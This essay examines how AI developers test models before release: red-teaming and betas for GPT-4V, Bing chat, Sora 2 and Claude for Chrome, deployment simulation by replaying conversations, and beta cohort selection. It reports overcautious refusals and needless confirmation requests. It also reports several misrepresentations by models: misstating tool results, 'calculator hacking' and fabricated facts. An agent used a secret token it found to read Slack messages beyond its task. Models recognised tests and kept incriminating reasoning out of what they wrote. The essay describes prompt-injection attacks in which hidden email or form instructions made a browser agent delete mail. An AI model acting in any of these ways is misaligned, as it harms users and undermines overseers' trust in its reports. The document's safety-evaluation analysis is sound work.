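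The red team's findings gave OpenAI a reason to refuse more requests about pictures of people, while the blind testers' findings gave it a reason to refuse fewer. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, an early version of the model dwelt on her weight. OpenAI used examples from the red team to train the model to refuse requests for unfounded judgements about people, and in the company's own tests the model refused 100% of them. OpenAI called this approach conservative. A developer can weigh both groups' evidence by counting needless refusals as failures and rating their severity. People who depend on the answers can judge that severity much better than a red team can.

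OpenAI dates the early access but not the red-teaming, so it is unclear which group found the shared problems first. It says the alpha data helped refine its evaluations, models and safeguards. But it credits one of the individual fixes it describes to the red team's examples, and none to the alpha traffic.

### Bing chat: what happens in long conversations

Microsoft also did a good deal of testing before it previewed Bing chat in February 2023. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company and OpenAI began red-teaming the underlying model, GPT-4, in late summer 2022. Experts then red-teamed the chatbot itself in many rounds. Other testers looked for shortcomings in its features without acting as attackers.

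A week into the preview of Bing's chatbot, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up. Users also liked the references to sources, but the chatbot struggled with very recent information such as live sports scores. Microsoft planned to give the model four times as much source material for questions about exact figures, such as those in financial reports. Some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which Microsoft admitted it had not fully envisioned.

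In conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft thought that long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. It said that most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. Ratings were mostly favourable despite this serious fault, as they were for the sycophantic GPT-4o update two years later.

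The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose was one of a few people who had talked to Microsoft's Bing chatbot for two hours. During their conversation, the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and its reply. It explained in its next *The new Bing & Edge* post that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

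Four days later, Microsoft reported that many users wanted longer chats back. It also said that its internal testing would not typically find long, intricate conversations, and that it was running a limited preview to discover such uses. It soon raised the limit to six turns, and it also added a turn counter and a choice of tone, from precise to creative. By 1 June the limit was 30 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

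Microsoft was adding the chatbot to its phone apps less than a week after the main fixes, though people still had to join a waitlist, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023). When Microsoft (2023) widened the preview in May, it called what it had learned from real-world testing "critical to our success".

Scott's word "impossible" is too strong. If each message is either a question or a reply, a conversation of 50 messages contains about 25 questions. Conversations with at least 15 questions must then have made up at least 1% of the total, and probably more, so a few hundred ordinary conversations would have included several. A red team could also have held one deliberately, since it only requires someone willing to keep typing for an hour or two. Microsoft's red team describes long conversations of this sort in its 2025 account. The preview did show that people wanted to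 talk to a search engine for that long, which its testers had little reason to expect.

Users had also reported the behaviour before the preview began. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a 2022 test in India in which the chatbot told a user that she was "irrelevant and doomed". She posted this on a Microsoft forum, where another user wrote that the company should fix the bot completely or remove it. A customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports Scott's remark alongside this earlier complaint.

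Microsoft's statements about the Indian test are hard to reconcile. Matsakis reported that Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, first said Sydney had operated in several markets for a year without any complaints of this kind. He later conceded that his team seemed to have overlooked some. Yet The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies that users had posted about since November. Parakhin may have been unaware of complaints that the engineers knew about.

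An earlier limited test had produced a warning, but Microsoft still launched the Bing preview without a limit on the length of conversations. Bing shows a company making too little use of real users' reports at least as clearly as it shows that only real users can expose certain faults, which is the lesson often drawn from it.

### Sora 2: real people and famous characters

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, along with a social app for sharing ten-second clips. Users could create a "cameo", a digital version of themselves, and let other people put it in videos.

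OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) names the misuse of people's likenesses as a risk and lists the rules for the launch. The app was not supposed to generate public figures from a written prompt, or any other real person who had not consented through a cameo. Outside red-teamers had tested the likeness policies and tried to get around the safeguards.

OpenAI's invitations to its Sora app limited who could make videos, but not who saw them. BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025) reported that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, although it was available only in the US and Canada, and that its clips flooded other social networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters, "We thought we could slow down the ramp; that didn't happen," according to Field's *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (2025).

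The first rule OpenAI changed was the one on fictional characters. At launch, studios had to tell OpenAI if they did not want their characters to appear. Cartoon Brew reported that the app quickly filled with characters from shows such as *South Park* and *Dragon Ball Z*, and Field mentions a Nazi SpongeBob. Three days after the launch, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised rightsholders more detailed control, similar to the opt-in system for people's likenesses.

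In its launch post, OpenAI promised users control over who could use their cameo, but many also wanted to control what it was used for. Altman had expected people to make their cameo either public or private, and was surprised that many were happy to let strangers use it as long as it did not say anything offensive. Within a week, OpenAI therefore let people attach written instructions to a cameo, such as a ban on political commentary.

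The next complaints came from people who were not users. WYSU (2025) reported that fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police had spread across social media. After King's estate complained, OpenAI blocked videos of him in mid-October. It said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that their estates should have the final say. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had generated videos of him too, although OpenAI's policy required his consent. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reported that OpenAI apologised and agreed to work with the actors' union and talent agencies to strengthen its safeguards.

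The Cranston and King cases are different kinds of failure. In Cranston's case, OpenAI had the right rule, but its safeguard did not enforce it reliably. Red-teamers had worked on this problem, but some failures are to be expected at such a scale. In OpenAI's tests, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used somebody's likeness. OpenAI published no figure for other videos of celebrities, but if the safeguards blocked the same share of those, they would still let through 1,600 of every 100,000 attempts.

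The rule itself was the problem in the cases of King and the cartoon characters. OpenAI's red-teamers concentrated on content that its policies prohibited. By that standard, a video that the policies allowed was not a failure, even if it upset the family of the man in it. The users who made the King videos had no complaint to report, so a developer who studied only its users' ratings and feedback could have concluded that the feature was a success.

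People made far more videos per person than OpenAI had expected, and many made them for a single friend or a small group chat. Altman said the app was "not a great fit" for this. No red team would have looked for these habits, which affect both the cost of the service and how many people see a bad video.

On 29 October, OpenAI dropped the invitation requirement in the US, Canada, Japan and Korea, for what it called a limited time. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the campaign group Public Citizen had demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 and had accused it of habitually rushing unsafe products to market. In his remarks to reporters, Altman argued that people do not pay attention to a technology until they can use it, and that he knew of no other way to help society adapt. This defence is more convincing for cameos than for King. People may well need to see their own face in a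 stranger's video before they know how they feel about it, but OpenAI could have asked King's estate before the launch.

### Claude for Chrome: a pilot with few published results

Anthropic's Chrome extension lets Claude click buttons, fill in forms and work through websites for the user. Its main security problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them. Two days before the pilot began on 26 August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison predicted that nobody could build such an extension safely. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks.

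Anthropic's announcement, *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), contains the pilot's best-known figures. Anthropic had tested 123 attacks in 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one, Claude read an email, supposedly from the user's employer, with a request to clean up the mailbox, and deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic also tested four types of attack specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people can't see. Its safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero.

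All of these results, including the fall from 23.6% to 11.2%, come from red-teaming before the pilot. Anthropic wanted the pilot's 1,000 users to provide information that its own testing could not, about the requests people really make, the websites they visit and the malicious content they come across. It planned to use this information to improve its models, the classifiers that detect attacks, and the controls over what Claude may do.

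Anthropic has published very little of what it learned from the Claude in Chrome pilot. The extension became available to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to all paying subscribers on 18 December. During the pilot Anthropic added scheduled tasks and the ability to work across several tabs, and its *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) lists a way to teach Claude a task by recording the steps. The clearest finding about users is that they most often asked for a connection to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which lets programmers write software in one window while Claude tests it in the browser.

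When Anthropic widened access in November, it directed readers to a security post for its "learnings from the pilot". In that post, it reports another round of red-teaming, this time by an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each test environment.

| Model | Attack success with the old safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 2.0% |
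| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.6% | 1.4% |

This is a large improvement, and most of it came from the safeguards, since the older model also became much safer. The 1.4% is not directly comparable with the 11.2% from August because the tests were different. Anthropic attributes the progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and human red-teaming. It had planned to use examples from the pilot to improve the classifiers, but it does not say whether it did. It also does not report how many attacks the pilot's users encountered, whether any succeeded, or how often the safeguards interrupted harmless work.

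The pilot may have encountered very few attacks. If each of the 1,000 users had Claude open 20 pages a day for 90 days, and one page in a million contained an attack on this kind of extension, Claude would have opened 1.8 million pages and encountered about two attacks. At the August success rate of 11.2%, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.2. The real frequency of attacks could be much higher or lower, but several of Anthropic's precautions would have reduced it. Anthropic blocked financial, adult and piracy sites, advised users to begin with sites they trusted, and looked for testers without sensitive set-ups. These were sensible ways to protect people, but they also made the pilot less informative about attacks.

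### How far to trust these cases

Most of the evidence about what users did comes from the companies that ran the trials. They have an incentive to say that a trial taught them something, because that helps justify letting people use an unfinished product, and to leave out embarrassing results. Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested its chatbot in India, and journalists made the complaints from there widely known. The lack of published attacks from the Chrome pilot is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Sora is a partial exception, because its failures were public and the people who objected had lawyers and a union.

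None of the companies gave red teaming and limited release an equal chance either. OpenAI thanks 25 outside testers by name for their work on GPT-4V, while at least 17,000 people used it during early access. If thousands of users notice something that 25 experts missed, the reason may be the number of users rather than their real use of the model. A fair comparison would give a red team and a cohort of users the same version of a model and the same budget, and ask reviewers to judge the findings without knowing which group produced them. The red team would also need permission to look for dull failures and badly chosen rules, which companies don't usually ask red teams to do.

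Some of the findings did not require a release. An afternoon of interviews with blind people would probably have revealed that they wanted descriptions of faces, and patient testers could have found out how Bing behaved after 15 questions. The findings most likely to have required real use are the conditions people wanted to place on their Sora cameos. Altman said that many people changed their minds about making a cameo public, and that seeing the videos felt different from what people had expected. If so, even a careful survey before the launch would have recorded opinions that many respondents would later change.

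## Replaying recorded conversations before users get access

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can replay recorded conversations to see how an unreleased model would have answered, without exposing users to the new model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presented this method, called deployment simulation, in June. For the earlier expected harm formula, the company takes $p_k$, the share of each kind of use, from the old model's users and measures $f_k$, the probability of failure, on the new model.

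*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### The procedure

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying details.
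2. It picks a user message in each conversation and deletes everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. For each known kind of misbehaviour, a grader (another model with fixed instructions) labels every reply. The share it flags is the forecast.
6. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on production traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

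Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for the monthly payment on a mortgage, then asked how it would change over 20 years. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to the second question and has GPT-5.4 answer it. GPT-5.4 might do the calculation with its web browser while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this behaviour "calculator hacking", and a grader should flag it.

The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concerned unsafe content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The team used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and anything with an attached file. People may well save their most sensitive questions for temporary chats, so the sample could understate some risks.

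### How accurate the forecasts were

In the best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where a category of unsafe content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Williams and colleagues compared this with OpenAI's usual test set of "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test set predicted the direction correctly in seven cases (54%).

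Three of the test set's six misses were on extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so the test set showed no change, which the team counted as a wrong answer. Without those three cases, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the test set seven, a much smaller lead. A forum version of the paper, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases that the team tested retrospectively.

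The simulation also gives a rate, which hand-picked prompts can't do directly. Across all forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
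| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results is impressive because OpenAI could have known, before anyone used the model, that the rate would more than triple. But the calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer who compared it with GPT-5.2's rate would have expected a fall of about 85%, and the rate tripled instead.

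Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its large errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the gains elsewhere. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error was about 1.5 for both methods.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These changes matter most, but a developer doesn't know before a release which categories they will be. Choosing them afterwards also puts the simpler method at a disadvantage, because it assumes no change and so must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of them. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories.

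Williams and colleagues report that the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. This was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. But it was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the test, so the result is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer or subtler. Replaying conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, would presumably have produced many flattering replies, but without a grader for sycophancy, OpenAI would have learned of the problem only if the audit had flagged it.

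### What OpenAI registered in advance

OpenAI says in its summary that it "pre-registered" the GPT-5.4 forecasts. This is true, but it filed only the first set before the release. The team filed that set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. By then GPT-5.4 was in public use and the two weeks of traffic that the team planned to measure, 12 to 26 March, were over. Nobody on the team looked at the results from that traffic until 21 April, so the team made the revised forecasts without knowing the outcomes.

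After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its figures for the rival methods. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse, and the team published the results from all three stages. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no advantage.

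| Forecasts | Against assuming no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts OpenAI actually made before the release did not clearly beat either method. The team says even the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because they corrected the figures after seeing the outcomes.

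The method is useful partly because a developer can publish its forecasts and let people check them later. This is harder if the method keeps changing. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it had changed the simulation so much since the previous card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of some misbehaviour when model $X$ answers prompts recorded with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the rate when $X$ is in real use. Then

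$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the forecast divided by the observed rate, so it equals 1 if the forecast is perfect. In the first fraction on the right, the same model answers old and new prompts in the same simulation, so only a change in the prompts can move it away from 1. The last fraction compares GPT-5.4's simulated and real replies to its own users' prompts, so it measures how far the simulation departs from the product. If one of these fractions is 2 and the other is ½, they cancel and the forecast looks perfect by luck.

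Williams and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that the imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. When OpenAI later replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for unsafe content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, so the simulation was still not exact.

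For the typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although the biggest jumps came with new models. OpenAI was adjusting ChatGPT's instructions during these months, which makes the comparison less reliable. It still suggests that a developer should replay its most recent conversations rather than a sample spread over several months.

### Simulating tools for agents

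Replaying a chat is relatively easy because the new model needs only the text. Coding agents are harder to replay because they may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as reading files, running commands and sending requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

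OpenAI's solution is to have another language model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of its coding agent, Codex. They showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated versions of the same final turn and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean it was guessing.

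The team had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and a more capable judge might notice more differences. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, which is still fairly close to guessing.

GPT-5.6 Sol's release provides better evidence. OpenAI forecast that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' use showed increases similar in size to those forecast. For Astra, a replay of 54,218 internal tasks produced 34 flags for actions at least this serious, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI cautions that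 these results do not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the agent differently.

### Models that recognise tests

Replay may also help because a model can behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. In its research on situational awareness, OpenAI says such behaviour has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

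Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the evaluations easy to identify. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

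The researchers also looked in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for comments about being tested. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of cases in real use, compared with 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment evaluations. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use.

These results are from a chat model, and the results for agents are less encouraging. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Tool errors and unexpected changes to files may explain some of this, since they also prompt comments about being tested in real use, according to a reply under the forum version of the paper.

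OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behaviour by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check works only if a model that recognises a test writes that down. The same system card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These differences also affect the forecasts, because the graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the same reasoning.

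### Replays by outside auditors

Outsiders, who can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People let their chats be published in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Their WildChat predictions of which of two models would do better in a category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

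That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. About two-thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are just a greeting. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that WildChat even elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use. Auditors usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only a little, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts for concealed uncertainty much worse.

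Replaying WildChat conversations is a poor way to predict how agents will behave. In the six categories most closely related to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. An auditor could use WildChat to check whether a new chat model is more likely to produce hateful text, but shouldn't rely on it to predict what a coding agent will do with somebody's files.

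Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies. Anthropic researchers had tested 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that generates artificial scenarios, and the two rankings of those models almost matched. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about dangerous behaviour or, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

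### When a developer still needs a beta

Replay depends on the new model's users wanting roughly what the old model's users wanted, and a new ability can change what people want. When OpenAI added image-reading with GPT-4V, it had no earlier ChatGPT conversations with photos to replay. Even in 2026, it left conversations with images out of its GPT-5.6 forecasts. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay works when models' abilities change suddenly.

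Replay also tests only one reply. If the new model writes the eleventh reply in a conversation, the old model wrote the first ten, so a fault that builds up gradually may never appear. Bing's chatbot became strange in long conversations, but a replay might have missed this, because it could have placed the chatbot at the end of a conversation in which another model's replies had all been calm. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but those experiments were preliminary, and the users in the recordings were responding to a different model.

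The method can also miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has about a 90% chance of missing it. In the example of the invented chatbot, both possible rates of criminal attacks were well below OpenAI's limit. A developer could replay more of the risky conversations and correct for this in its calculations, but it can't replay an attack that nobody has tried yet.

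Finally, nobody reads the new reply, so replay can't show how it affects people. A grader can detect that the model refused to describe a face, but not that a blind user badly wanted the description or that a video has upset the family of the man in it.

These gaps matter less for a new version of an existing chat model, and the small effect of changing prompts considerably weakens the case for a beta. A developer can learn more about common misbehaviour from a million replayed conversations than from 10,000 beta conversations. But the evidence covers only text chats with closely related models. The team also measured GPT-5.4's traffic only in its second and third weeks, when many people may still have been using it as they had used GPT-5.2.

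The same finding also suggests using a small beta to check the forecast, because its users are on the real product and it avoids the errors that an imperfect simulation introduces. At the true rate, 10,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would have contained three or four cases of calculator hacking, compared with about 0.2 at the forecast rate. Few users would have noticed them, but OpenAI could have run its graders on the beta's traffic and discovered that the forecast was badly wrong before releasing the model to everyone.

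## Choosing the testers and the terms of access

A small beta is a useful check on a forecast only if its users behave roughly like the people who will get the product later. Often they don't, because beta testers tend to be more enthusiastic and skilled than the general public, and the terms of access also change how they behave.

### Who gets in

Developers usually recruit from six groups.

| Cohort | What it shows best | Whom it leaves out | Partial remedy |
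|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Faults in everyday work, with full logs | People who don't know how such models work | Quotas for staff outside technical teams |
| Invited experts | Errors that only a specialist would recognise | Ordinary users, and fields that nobody thought to invite | Quotas by field, language and country |
| Business customers | Performance on real workloads | Consumers, and often the customers' own users | Stratified sampling by size and industry |
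| Paying volunteers | What committed users do with the product | Casual users and people who can't afford it | Free places for non-subscribers |
| People on a waitlist | Uses that enthusiasts think of | People who never heard of the list | Questions at sign-up, then stratified sampling |
| A random share of users | How common each use is among current users | Non-users and many occasional users | A longer test, or reweighting by frequency of use |

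With a quota, the developer decides how many people it wants from each group and admits people until each group is full. Stratified sampling starts from a list of candidates and draws people at random within each group, so it doesn't favour whoever replied first. With reweighting, the developer counts the results from under-represented groups more heavily after the trial.

Employees usually test a model first, because the developer can see almost everything they do and can withdraw the model without upsetting customers. But employees know what these models are bad at and may avoid those tasks without thinking. Reserving some test places for the legal department helps a little, though lawyers at an AI company have probably also used more chatbots than most people.

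Business customers vary, so it matters which ones a developer picks. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI did not name the 20 partners in its GPT-5.6 preview. Outsiders therefore can't tell which industries or countries were missing.

A random share of existing users is the best of the six for measuring ordinary use, because the testers haven't volunteered. It works less well for social products. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) assume that one user's results don't depend on which version other users have, but acknowledge that this can fail on social media. If OpenAI had given the Sora app to a random 1% of ChatGPT users, most of them would have found few friends there, so OpenAI would have learned little about what friends do with each other's faces.

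### Early adopters and heavy users

The first people to try a product can be very different from later users. In ChatGPT's first few weeks, as many as 80% of its users were male, according to an OpenAI estimate in Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025). OpenAI later found that typically feminine names made up 37% of the names it could classify in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Names are a rough guide to gender, but the change is too large to dismiss. A developer that studied only the first month would have learned mostly about men who try new chatbots early.

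How long testers have used a model also matters. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10% higher success rate in their conversations, which their choice of tasks and their country did not explain. More sophisticated people may have signed up first, in which case a beta full of early adopters would make the product look better than it will seem to the public. Or people may improve with practice, and a beta full of beginners would then make it look worse than it will seem to them a few months later. A developer could separate the two explanations by following the same testers over time. Practice should raise each person's success rate, while sophisticated early adopters should do well from their first week.

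Even a random sample contains too many heavy users if the test is short. Wang and colleagues imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes all of the first group and about 50 of the second, so heavy users make up two-thirds of the sample instead of half. In general, somebody who uses a product with probability $p$ on any given day will appear in a test of $k$ days with probability

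$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Someone who uses a chatbot about one day in thirty has a 10% chance of appearing in a three-day test and a 64% chance of appearing in a thirty-day one, while a daily user is certain to appear in both.

Longer tests reduce the bias, but slowly: if a product has many very light users, doubling the length of the test only halves it. Wang and colleagues propose a correction that recalculates the result with each day left out in turn, to estimate how much the test's length affects it, and then extrapolates to a very long test. In a simulated 14-day test where the true effect was 0.333, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.022 on average. The corrected estimate was off by 0.002, within the simulation's margin of error.

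They also simulated a novelty effect, in which a new feature affected people most on the first days they used it. The uncorrected error was 0.037, and the correction reduced it only to 0.013. New users of a chatbot may spend the first evening on playful requests, such as limericks, and a developer who ends the trial after a weekend will overestimate the demand for them. The simplest precaution is to run the trial for several weeks and compare each tester's first week with later ones.

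### When reweighting works

Suppose that programmers account for most of the conversations in a chatbot's beta but will account for only a fifth after release.

| Group | Share of beta | Share after release | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 80% | 20% | 1% |
| Other people writing in English | 15% | 50% | 6% |
| People writing in other languages | 5% | 30% | 20% |

The beta's overall failure rate is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.7%. With the shares expected after release, it is 0.20 × 1% + 0.50 × 6% + 0.30 × 20% = 9.2%. Reweighting gives the right answer here if the developer knows the later shares and the testers in each group are typical of it. But each conversation in another language now counts 24 times as much as one with a programmer, so a few odd conversations can change the result a lot.

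Now suppose that the beta was only in English. If $r$ is the failure rate in other languages, all the developer can calculate is

$$0.20 \times 1\% + 0.50 \times 6\% + 0.30\,r = 3.2\% + 0.30\,r$$

Since $r$ could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate could be between 3.2% and 33.2%. Assuming that the missing group would have the same failure rate as other people writing in English gives 5.0%, little more than half the true figure, and the beta's data would not show that the assumption was wrong. The developer has to recruit some of the missing people, estimate their failure rate another way (for example by replaying recorded conversations in those languages) or release the product only in English at first.

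Reweighting can also fail when every group is present. For example, the few testers who wrote in other languages might have been bilingual enthusiasts who switched to English whenever the chatbot struggled, which kept their failure rate to 8%. The reweighted total would then be 5.6%, which is far too low even though the developer calculated it correctly.

Good evidence from ordinary software shows that adjustment can help. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) covered crashes, hangs and usage among millions of Windows users. Of the 18 usage characteristics examined, the five most important included how many programs people ran and whether the manufacturer had pre-installed Windows. All five differed between the beta and the released version, and adjusting for them made predictions of quality about 59% more accurate.

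Chatbot developers have a harder time finding out who their testers are. A computer can automatically report how many programs it runs, but a developer can't easily tell from a chat log whether the user is a beginner or would notice a wrong answer. Developers can ask, but not everybody replies. Mozilla surveyed users of its Firefox 4 beta in 2010, partly to find out which groups were missing, and got over 30,000 responses, from roughly 7% of them. Those who answered had volunteered first for the beta and then for the survey. Requiring testers to answer a few questions at sign-up would avoid this second round of self-selection.

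### A few days with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after giving a small group of business customers access for a few days. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four of them tested it: Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers; Shopify, an online commerce company; and bolt.new and Lovable, which let people build apps by describing them.

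All four began with their hardest problems. Harvey brought in experienced lawyers and ran its own set of legal tasks, on which Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Testers at bolt.new kept their first impressions to themselves to avoid biasing each other, an easy precaution that other trials could copy. One bolt.new developer had a bug that the previous model had failed to fix in at least five attempts, and Opus 4.6 diagnosed it on the first try.

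In a few days, a company with its own test set and a stock of unsolved problems can see whether a new model is better than the last one at work the company already understands. It can also check whether the model breaks its existing software. It learns much less about how often the model fails in normal use, because its staff chose the problems for their difficulty.

The formula for occasional users also applies to occasional tasks. A job that comes up one day in thirty, such as closing the month's accounts, has only about a 10% chance of coming up during a three-day trial. A few days also can't show whether a program will still be easy to maintain six months later. The customers' own users, who might have asked for different things, had to wait for the public launch.

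The testers' enthusiasm also makes the results hard to interpret. A Shopify engineer asked the model to move something to another menu, and it added many details he had not requested. He was delighted, but another user might have had to spend time removing them. A second Shopify engineer said this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give.

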